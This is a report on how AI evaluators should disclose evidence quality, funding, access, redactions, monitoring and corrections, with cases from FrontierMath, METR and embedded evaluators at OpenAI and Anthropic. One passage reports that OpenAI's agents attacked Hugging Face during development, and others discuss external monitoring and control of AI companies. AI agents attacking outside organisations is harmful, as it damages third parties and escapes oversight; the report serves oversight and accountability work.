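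Wu and colleagues record five kinds of evidence separately, including where the tests came from and how reviewers settled doubtful cases. They give no overall score, so a strength in one kind cannot hide a weakness in another. They have not yet tested whether different raters would complete the record the same way.

The best solution for item 9 is a short scale combined with free text. Three grades are enough if they depend on the conclusion the evaluator wants to draw:

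| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | Known gaps and faults could not materially change the result. |
| Limited | They could change the size of the result but not the main conclusion. |
| Insufficient | They could reverse the conclusion. |

The weakest essential piece of information should decide the grade. This proposed scale is untested. Before publishing grades, an evaluator should have two people grade the same statements separately and report how often they agree.

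### A weak and an adequate statement

Suppose an evaluator tests an invented model on SWE-bench Verified. A weak statement might read:

> We used SWE-bench Verified, an industry-standard benchmark that human experts have validated. Contamination and other limitations may affect the results. We consider our information reliable and at least as good as the information used in comparable evaluations.

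All of this could be true, but it would be equally true of almost any other score on the benchmark. An adequate statement is longer:

> We rate our information as limited for the claim that the model can fix most small faults in well-known Python projects, and insufficient for any claim about unfamiliar code. We relied on the benchmark's tasks and tests, our own logs, and the developer's account of its training data. We ran 484 of the 500 tasks, without network access and with later changes to the code removed, and the model passed 377 (77.9%). Two engineers read a random sample of its patches and judged 6 of 50 passing patches wrong and 6 of 30 failing patches correct. The developer told us that it had removed the benchmark's solutions from the training data, but refused to let us search the data ourselves. We had no unpublished tasks for comparison. OpenAI's 2026 audit found faults in 82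 of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently, and did not cover the other 362. We used the same number of tasks as Epoch AI's published method for this benchmark, with similar protections against copying, and added the check by engineers. Our information is weaker than that behind a test with privately written tasks, because the model may have seen these tasks in training.

Readers can use the engineers' check to correct the score. If 12% of the 377 passing patches are wrong and 20% of the 107 failing ones are correct, the model solved about 353 of the 484 tasks, or 73%. Because the engineers read only 80 patches, this figure is uncertain by about 8 percentage points in either direction. The model probably solved most of the tasks, so "limited" is the right grade for the first claim. The check cannot show how many of those solutions the model remembered, so the information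 remains insufficient for the second claim.

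## Stating who paid, who checked and what is withheld

Even if an evaluator uses good test items and calculates the uncertainty correctly, readers can still be misled if the developer pays for the work, decides what the evaluator sees or removes some of the findings. Readers can't tell from the score whether any of this happened. In the adapted form, conflicts of interest belong under item 10, limits on access under item 5, and outside checks under items 6 and 15.

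### FrontierMath and its funder

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for its new model o3. That same day, Epoch AI revised its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support, which earlier versions had not mentioned. OpenAI's support became widely known only in January 2025, through a post on LessWrong. According to the post, some people who had worked on the problems had not known about the support.

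Epoch AI confirmed the main points. Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Later that month, Epoch AI clarified that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to their solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI was also preparing a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

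None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was genuine but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. That gap isn't proof of cheating, because OpenAI may have used more computing power, a different harness and a different selection of problems. But readers in December did not know that the company reporting the score also owned the questions and had the answers. A short entry next to the score would have told them:

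> OpenAI paid Epoch AI to write these problems and owns them. It has the solutions and has agreed verbally not to train on them. OpenAI ran this test itself, and Epoch AI has not confirmed the result.

An evaluator that signs a contract like Epoch AI's cannot truthfully complete item 10 when it publishes, so it should secure the right to name its funder before work begins.

### What reports leave out

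Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a template for the circumstances of an evaluation, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with 10 experts. Evaluators should explain their choices, assumptions and limitations throughout, and report six features. Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each feature, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account:

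| Feature | Information the report should give | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The scope, purpose and type of evaluation | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure and the meaning of the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Access to the model, active safeguards, time, computing power and funding | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the evaluators got the job, who paid them and what incentives they had | 0.15 |
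| Review | Independent review, contact details and a way to request corrections | 1.10 |

Thirteen of the 20 reports contained nothing about access, and 17 contained nothing about integrity. The three that mentioned integrity came from two developers, Cohere and Google. All seven reports by outside evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and government institutes, scored zero on integrity, although readers are most likely to rely on an outsider's independence.

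The survey measures only what the reports contained, not whether anyone behaved badly. The newest report it covers dates from February 2025, and some evaluators have since begun to publish their working conditions under AEF-1. A zero also means less for a developer that tested its own model, because it had no outside evaluator to select or pay.

### Payment and other ties

The entries below concern an invented evaluator and show what item 10 needs:

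| Entry | Weak | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | "This was an independent evaluation." | The developer paid a fixed fee of $200,000, none of which depended on the findings, and supplied free use of its models worth about $40,000. |
| Other business | "We manage all potential conflicts." | Another of our departments helps the developer sell its products. That work brought in 12% of our revenue last year. |
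| Staff | "None of our staff work for the developer." | One of our five testers left the developer 14 months ago and still owns shares in it. Another discussed a job there during the test, and took no further part once the talks began. |
| Choice of tests | "We agreed the scope with the developer." | We chose four of the six tests. The developer proposed the other two and refused a seventh. |
| Publication | "The developer reviewed a draft." | The developer had ten days to point out errors and confidential details. We accepted three of its five requests and list all five in the appendix. It could not block publication. |

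An evaluator's other business with a developer can matter more than the fee for the evaluation. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outsider who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, would rule out such an arrangement if the other business is significant. It also opposes any payment that depends on the findings.

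METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but the companies give it access and free use of their models. METR disclosed that this arrangement "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with such staff. This is a good disclosure because METR identifies the incentive and does not treat the lack of a fee as proof of independence.

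AEF-1 asks whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this wording misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, for example, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the correct answer was "no". Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is METR's own disclosures page, so the problem is the question's wording rather than concealment. The journal PNAS asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months, and item 10 could use the same period.

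Item 10 should also cover the developer's competitors, who may gain from a bad result. Goodfire, one of four organisations that agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI from the inside, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not prevent the assessment. Goodfire may also have had an incentive to favour OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, mentions a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

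Excluding everyone with a tie would leave few qualified people. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess during their careers. Bak-Coleman cites a compromise from medicine. Under the rules of two American heart associations, a panel member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. An AI evaluator could let a former employee of the developer explain the developer's systems but not grade the results or write the conclusions.

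### Alternatives to payment by the developer

Brundage and colleagues accept that companies will often pay their auditors. As safeguards, they call for compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between the industry and auditing. They also urge research into ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

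Evaluators could raise their own money, and Anthropic is discussing trials of this arrangement with nonprofits. But donations can also create conflicts of interest if the donors have invested in AI companies. Companies could instead pay into a common fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* models its proposal on TÜV, the German inspection associations that began by inspecting steam boilers. Boiler owners funded the associations jointly, so no inspector depended on a single owner. A public institute takes no money from companies but depends on a government that may want its own AI industry to succeed.

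The developer still controls access under all of these arrangements. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to evaluators. A well-funded nonprofit can refuse bad terms more easily than one that needs the fee, but it may then have nothing to evaluate. Whoever pays for the evaluation, item 10 should therefore state whether the evaluator expects to need the developer's cooperation again.

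### Tests, publication and signatures

An outside evaluator may confirm a developer's claims by repeating its test, or may add an independent method. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes both uses in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). Repeating the test can reveal a wrong calculation or an invented score, but not whether a different test would have been more suitable, so "independently confirmed" is too vague for item 6. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria.

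The choice of what to assess matters as much as the choice of method. In its planned assessment of OpenAI, METR will set its own priorities but will examine only one training run, OpenAI's largest so far of a particular type. If METR finds no problem in that run, readers will still know little about OpenAI's other runs.

Developers have a legitimate reason to see a draft, since they can correct mistakes and spot confidential details, but they should not be able to soften the conclusions. Under Apollo Research's terms for its four-month assessment of OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

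The terms are stricter for what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. Otherwise it needs OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

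When both the evaluator and the developer sign the adapted form, it should show who vouches for each entry and mark any entry the developer refused to sign for. Otherwise, readers may assume the developer's signature covers the whole form.

### What the evaluator could see

An entry on access should state what the evaluator requested, what it received, and what the developer refused. A list of what it received can, alone, look impressive even if the most useful material is missing.

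SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, which is unusually short, but short evaluation periods are common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. By contrast, METR analysed Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks in 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

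Access inside a company varies just as widely. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could deter employees who want to report a problem without OpenAI knowing.

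OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases also approve each member of the evaluators' teams. Mother Jones discloses that it has a conflict of its own because its parent company has sued OpenAI.

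A weak entry would be "The developer gave us deep access to its models and systems." An adequate one might read:

> We asked for 20 business days and received 15. We tested the release version and three earlier versions, which the developer selected. We read the training records for one of five training runs, and the developer refused access to the other four because of trade secrets. We asked to interview nine employees. Six agreed, two declined, and the developer did not approve the ninth. No manager attended the interviews.

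The entry separates the two employees who declined from the one the developer did not approve, because only the second case shows the developer limiting the evidence.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine all the company's relevant systems, procedures and risks. At the highest level, AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

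In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level that existing practice had reached, and recommended it as a starting point for advanced AI in general. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It requires more non-public information than AAL-1, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

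An evaluator could give its assurance level under item 5, but readers might wrongly assume that the level covers every number in the report. If an AAL-2 audit includes a benchmark score that the company calculated, the audit doesn't make that score more reliable unless the auditors checked it. No current audit can rule out deliberate deception, so the entry should also identify the facts that would change the conclusion if the developer had lied about them.

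### Whether access is evidence

The promises of September 2026 led some observers to ask what access would achieve. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful. Access gives an evaluator the chance to find a problem, but a reader also needs to know what the evaluator examined and how well. An evaluator allowed to read a million records, for example, may have opened only a thousand.

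A review at OpenAI earlier that year shows the difference. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. More access would have given the reviewers more to read. More time or staff might have helped, but METR's embedded team at Anthropic has only six people, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

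Evaluators reply that they cannot find some problems without access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also do damage while only the company's own staff are using it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and an outsider cannot discover this by questioning the model. Apollo has an interest in this argument, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the argument about timing doesn't depend on who makes it, since testing a model after development cannot prevent an incident that happens during development.

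The two arguments are compatible. Some conclusions require access, but access alone is not enough to support any conclusion, so the form should record both what access the evaluator had and how they used it. For example, an evaluator could write that AI agents searched all 40,000 transcripts and flagged 60 problems, and that people read 600 of the transcripts and confirmed 45 of the problems.

### Withholding details without misleading readers

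In its November 2026 report on Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the report. According to METR's summary of the redactions, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

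Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, which would increase the risks METR worried about. This is a serious reason, but readers could not judge whether it applied to each redaction. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

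Evaluators should mark each omission in the entry where the detail would have appeared, and give its kind and the reason. Three reasons are common, and each still leaves something to publish:

| Reason | Detail withheld | What the evaluator can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A question about making a pathogen more dangerous, and the model's answer | A harmless question of the same type and difficulty, the number of questions and the score |
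| Contamination | Test items that future models could learn from | A few items the evaluator no longer uses, and the source and number of the others |
| Trade secrets | The training method or the amount of computing power | A broad range, or whether the detail makes the result look better or worse |

Developers can abuse trade secrecy more easily than any other reason for withholding information, because they also benefit from hiding embarrassing facts. A useful test is whether a developer would have withheld the same detail if the finding had been favourable.

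When an independent body reviews the withheld details, as STREAM recommends, its statement belongs under item 15 of the adapted form, with a summary under item 6. It could read:

> The developer withheld all 60 questions and its prompts because they could help someone make a biological weapon. We read all of them, and they match the published description. We also regraded 40 of the model's 240 answers, chosen at random, and agreed with the developer on 38. We did not run the test. The developer did not pay us and could not edit this statement.

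The independent body's statement resembles the due diligence certificate on the loans behind a security. But a rating agency must publish even an unfavourable certificate, while an AI developer can request a statement and then withhold it without saying so. Before seeing the statement, developers should therefore commit to publishing it. The independent body should also choose its own sample of answers, because a developer can leave out doubtful ones, as a seller can with loans.

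Checking a test also takes more judgement than checking a loan. A reviewer can compare a borrower's stated income with a payslip, but two biologists may disagree about whether a question reflects a real step in making a weapon. The statement should therefore describe the reviewers' expertise and any disagreements among them.

The statement above shows that the questions exist and fit their description, and that the grading was mostly sound. Because the sample was 40 answers, the reviewers might still disagree with the developer on more than a tenth of the full set. They could not tell whether the developer had run other tests and withheld the results. Their statement also does not show that a low score means the model is harmless, because they checked the questions against a description and not against what an attacker would need to know. If the independent body relies on the developer for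 access or money, that body needs its own item 10 entry.

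## Monitoring, correcting and withdrawing a published result

An evaluation result describes one version of a model under one set of test conditions, so even a fully disclosed result can mislead readers a few months later. By then the evaluator has usually moved on to the next model, but the old score still appears in articles and comparison tables.

### Why results age

Developers often update a model without changing its name. The published score is still true of the old version, but readers will apply it to the new one. Similarly, if a developer relaxes a content filter, or someone publishes a way round it, a test that found few harmful answers no longer describes what users can get from the model.

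Better elicitation can show that an old capability score was too low. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the token budget on its FrontierMath benchmark tenfold because models increasingly exceeded the old one. It reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Comparisons between those models and the rest therefore partly reflected the difference in token budgets.

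A benchmark can also leak, as SWE-bench Verified did, or become too easy. METR measures time horizons with about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026). When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Either problem makes earlier results hard to compare with those of later models, though it doesn't falsify them.

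### The monitoring entry

Item 7 of the adapted form covers the data an evaluator uses to follow up a result, and item 11 covers the changes that would make the result outdated. The DBRS case showed that a description of monitoring can turn out to be false, so the entry should be specific enough that someone can later check whether the evaluator followed it.

The entries below concern a hypothetical test of a model's safeguards. At release, 2% of conversations in a random sample contained a harmful answer.

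| Part of the entry | Weak | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | "We monitor the model after release." | Each month, the developer checks 500 random conversations about computer security for harmful answers. We also follow published attacks on the model and other evaluators' results on our test. |
| Timing and responsibility | "Our team regularly reviews new evidence." | The developer sends us its count by the 10th of each month, and our head of safeguards publishes it within a week. Monitoring ends on 30 September 2027. |
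| Triggers for a new test | "We will update the result if necessary." | At least 16 harmful answers in one sample, a published attack that we can reproduce, or a new model version or content filter |
| Response | "We take incidents seriously." | We mark the result as under review within two days and repeat the test within 30. |

A trigger of 16 balances false alarms against missed problems. If the true rate is still 2%, a sample of 500 contains 10 harmful answers on average, and chance alone produces 16 or more in about one month in 20. If the rate doubles to 4%, the sample contains 16 or more in about 85% of months. A trigger of 20 would reduce false alarms to about one month in 300, but the evaluator would miss a doubled rate in almost half of the months.

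For a capability test, the most useful trigger for reviewing a published result may be another evaluator's score for the same model version. The trigger should depend on the confidence interval for the difference between the two scores. Checking only whether the second score falls outside the first test's interval is too sensitive. If two equally large tests measure the same ability with different questions, the second score will fall outside the first test's 95% interval about 17% of the time.

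Third-party evaluators rarely have usage data, so the entry should name whoever supplies the count. Methods for this work are also at an early stage. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says METR may explore how companies could track and investigate concerning behaviour by AI systems in the real world. An evaluator with no data and no budget for monitoring can write "We will not follow up this result" and give a date after which readers should no longer rely on the result.

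### Types of notice

The rating actions in the SEC's rule also work for AI evaluations, with some changes:

| Action | When it applies | What the notice needs |
|---|---|---|
| First result | The evaluator publishes a score for a model version for the first time | The full form, and the word "provisional" if runs are missing |
| Under review | A suspected fault could materially change the result | The suspected fault, its likely direction and the date of the next update |
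| Revision | The evaluator corrects an error or repeats the test on the same version | Old and new scores, the cause, every affected result, and whether old and new scores are comparable |
| Reviewed confirmation | The evaluator has checked the result again and kept it | What it checked, any new evidence and the date of the next check |
| Withdrawal | The result no longer supports its conclusion | The reason, the old score and any replacement |

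A revision of an AI result should mean only that the measurement has changed, unlike a credit rating upgrade, which usually means that the agency thinks the borrower has become safer. A new version of the model needs its own initial result, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the model improved or the evaluator corrected a mistake.

Epoch AI's test of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 shows why some first results need the "provisional" label. On the hardest part of FrontierMath, technical errors interrupted Grok 4's attempts at 8 of the 48 problems. Epoch AI scored those attempts anyway, so they would generally count as wrong, and disclosed this next to the score of 2% (one problem out of 48). If Grok 4 had solved all 8, its score would have been about 19%.

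Confirming a result should involve more than comparing totals, because similar totals can hide mismatched questions or empty answers. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a widely used testing framework, and compared the score for each answer with the official one. On one benchmark, the official test and the rerun used different questions despite following the same recipe. On another, the official answers from a model called Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores.

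Evaluators should withdraw a result only for reasons on a fixed list, such as a faulty test, leaked test questions, scores that have reached the test's maximum, or the retirement of the model. As with credit ratings, a fixed list makes it harder to drop an embarrassing result quietly. The old score should stay visible and be clearly labelled as withdrawn, so that people who have used it can find out what happened.

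### METR's correction of March 2026

METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation penalized large values of β, a technique called regularization. METR later called this a mistake because it made the curves too flat.

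A small change in the slope, β, can change the horizon substantially. If a hypothetical model completes 70% of four-hour tasks, raising β from 0.6 to 0.7 while keeping the curve through that point lowers the 50% horizon by 18%, from 16.4 to 13.4 hours. The 80% horizon rises from 98 to 111 minutes. METR's real calculation uses all the tasks, but the correction had the same pattern for strong models. It cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons.

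Aigazine reported METR's original estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. The corrected estimate was 11 hours 59 minutes, about 17% lower.

METR wrote "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements" in the update log on its results page, without giving the size or direction of the change or the models affected. METR also linked to a post on X about the correction in its progress report. On 20 March METR published a full explanation with the formula, the 20% figure and a chart of old and new horizons for every model. That was good disclosure, but anyone who had checked only the log before then would not have known whether the correction mattered.

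The version label also did not distinguish the corrected results from the earlier ones. When METR (2026) enlarged its tests from 170 to 228 tasks in January, it changed the label from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1 and kept the old series on its website. It did not change the label when it corrected the results in March, so Opus 4.6 has two different 50% horizons under the name "Time Horizon 1.1". METR added GPT-5.4 on 10 April, after the correction, so comparing GPT-5.4's horizon with the 14.5 hours given for Opus 4.6 in a February article would mix two methods.

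The correction hardly changes what readers should believe about Opus 4.6, because the new estimate is well inside the original interval. Other reasonable choices matter more. For example, METR found that using only its unpublished tasks would reduce the corrected estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. The correction matters somewhat more for the trend, because the penalty tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which exaggerated the growth between them. Even so, a 20% cut is about a third of one doubling, which is small compared with several years of growth.

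A better entry in the log would have been only a little longer:

> We removed a penalty that had made our success curves too flat. This lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (Claude Opus 4.6 falls from about 14.5 to 12 hours) and generally raises 80% horizons. The tasks and the models' answers have not changed. We have recalculated every model as version 1.1.1. These figures are not comparable with those in version 1.1.

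### The FrontierMath update of June 2026

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores once people had checked the flags. Because of this early warning, readers knew for the next month not to rely on the exact scores. AI evaluators should announce when a result is under review so that readers have this information.

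The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the number of problems corrected and removed in each part of the benchmark:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share of version 1 with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |

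Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of which are public. Epoch AI normally reports scores on the 41 private ones, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points.

Comparing the versions in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI wrote that the models' rankings were similar but their scores were "higher across the board". It also reported that the new leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The old page is still online, with its own changelog and "old" in its title.

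But neither the newsletter nor the changelog gives any model's score on both versions, so readers can't tell how much of a rise is due to the corrections. The effect could be large. A model that solved 20 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems and failed all 19 faulty ones would have scored 40%. Removing seven of the faulty problems would raise its score to 47%, and solving the 12 corrected ones as well would raise it to 74%, without any change to the model.

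Epoch AI could have solved this by also publishing each model's score on the 31 Tier 4 problems it did not change. It could have calculated these scores for older models from its existing records, without rerunning the models. The changelog also doesn't list the kinds of errors Epoch AI corrected. That information would help readers judge whether the old scores were always too low.

Epoch AI made a smaller correction in January 2026 that was easier to follow. Two Tier 4 problems were faulty. One had a grading error, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers and named the five models or settings that had got it right. The other had an error in the question itself, so Epoch AI reran every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved the corrected question. Epoch AI then changed the version number to 1.1.4. Each private problem was worth 2.1 points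 at the time, so readers could work out that no score had risen by more than 4.2 points.

### Machine-readable histories

A correction on the evaluator's website does not reach every copy of the old result. LLM Reference, a website that collects scores, lists a Tier 4 result from Epoch AI's data file for version 2 alongside a result from April 2026, which predates version 2. The site does not record the harness or the evaluator for the April result. If evaluators published results and corrections in a machine-readable format, such sites could separate the versions and update their copies automatically.

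Rating agencies already publish their rating histories this way, in XBRL. The closest equivalent in AI is Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public database. The EvalEval Coalition, which spans many research institutions, launched it in February 2026, and by May the database contained more than 200,000 results. Evaluation Cards draws on the same records.

| | XBRL rating histories | Every Eval Ever | Evaluation Cards |
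|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Initial ratings, upgrades, downgrades and withdrawals | One record per test run, with its source, model, settings and scores | Every Eval Ever records combined with information about models and benchmarks |
| Who maintains them | Each rating agency | Contributors submit records, and core maintainers decide disputes | The project's contributors and software |
| Completeness | Every such action in the classes the agency is registered for | Whatever contributors submit | Whatever its sources contain |
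| Changes | A new entry for each action | Accepted records stay fixed, with separate corrections and retractions | A voluntary status for a model or benchmark |

The biggest difference is that a rating agency must include the ratings it would rather leave out, while contributors to Every Eval Ever can choose to submit only flattering results. An evaluator can reduce this problem by listing which results are missing. METR, for example, warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and names GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a published time horizon.

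Every Eval Ever never overwrites an accepted record, which is the right approach for a history. It also keeps results that conflict. For example, the model LLaMA 65B has scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a general knowledge test, because the evaluators used different harnesses. Each run has a unique code, and Batzner and colleagues leave later users to decide which records are duplicates. But the only compulsory date is the date the record was created. The test date is optional, so a reader may be unable to tell whether a result came before or after a correction.

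An AI model can have several names, unlike a US bond, which has a standard code, called a CUSIP, that identifies it across the market. Every Eval Ever uses the developer's name followed by the model's, and its software tries to find the exact version in the test logs. For instance, it can turn "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini" into "openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18". Evaluation Cards goes further by matching different names to one stable identifier and listing the alternatives. Reuel and colleagues give "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as examples of names that can refer to the same model. Matching names prevents one model from appearing as three, but it could also merge two versions if a developer had updated the model behind an undated name.

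Benchmarks need version numbers for the same reason. Every Eval Ever can also store individual answers, each with a code calculated from the question and its reference answer, so the code changes if an evaluator corrects either one. The standard record includes the question, which Epoch AI would not want to publish for its private problems. But Epoch AI could release only the codes and the marks, which would let readers compare models across both versions of FrontierMath using only the unchanged problems.

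When a contributor also posts a result to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, the model's page shows the score and links to the full record, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. Readers can follow the link to check for a correction, but most people who glance at a score will not.

The status field in Evaluation Cards could warn readers, since it can mark a model or benchmark as maintained, deprecated or superseded, but so far Reuel and colleagues have found it filled in for 0.0% of benchmarks. It also can't mark an individual faulty result on an otherwise sound benchmark. Each result needs its own status, such as "current", "under review", "revised" or "withdrawn", with a link to the notice. The evaluator should set this status, and any website that copies the score should also copy the status.

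## Requiring the disclosure and checking it

No law yet requires developers or evaluators to publish anything as detailed as the adapted form. The European Union's code of practice comes closest, but the full report it calls for goes to a regulator. US state laws require public summaries but let the developer decide most of what goes in them.

### What each law or accord requires

| Instrument and dates | Information about evaluations | Who receives it | Cost of a breach |
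|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025; fines possible since August 2026) | All relevant results, test procedure, scoring, elicitation, human comparison, sample outputs, and evaluators' access | The EU's AI Office gets the full report; the public gets a summary where the risks make one necessary | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
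| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and third parties' involvement | The public | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same as in California | The public | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; audits from 2028) | Similar summaries in machine-readable form, and a yearly independent audit | The public, the attorney general and a state agency, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
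| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (rules for auditors by 2028, registry by 2029) | Auditors' methods, and changes in their funding and governance | A state agency and the legislature | No fine under SB 813, but an auditor can lose its official status |
| White House accord (29 September 2026) | Nothing specific | A committee of the company's board | None |

The safety chapter of the EU code applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the compulsory AI Act. Signatories send the AI Office a "Model Report", which is separate from the model card they publish. They must explain in the report how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how they elicited the model's abilities. They must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Because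 the samples are random, developers can't choose the most flattering answers.

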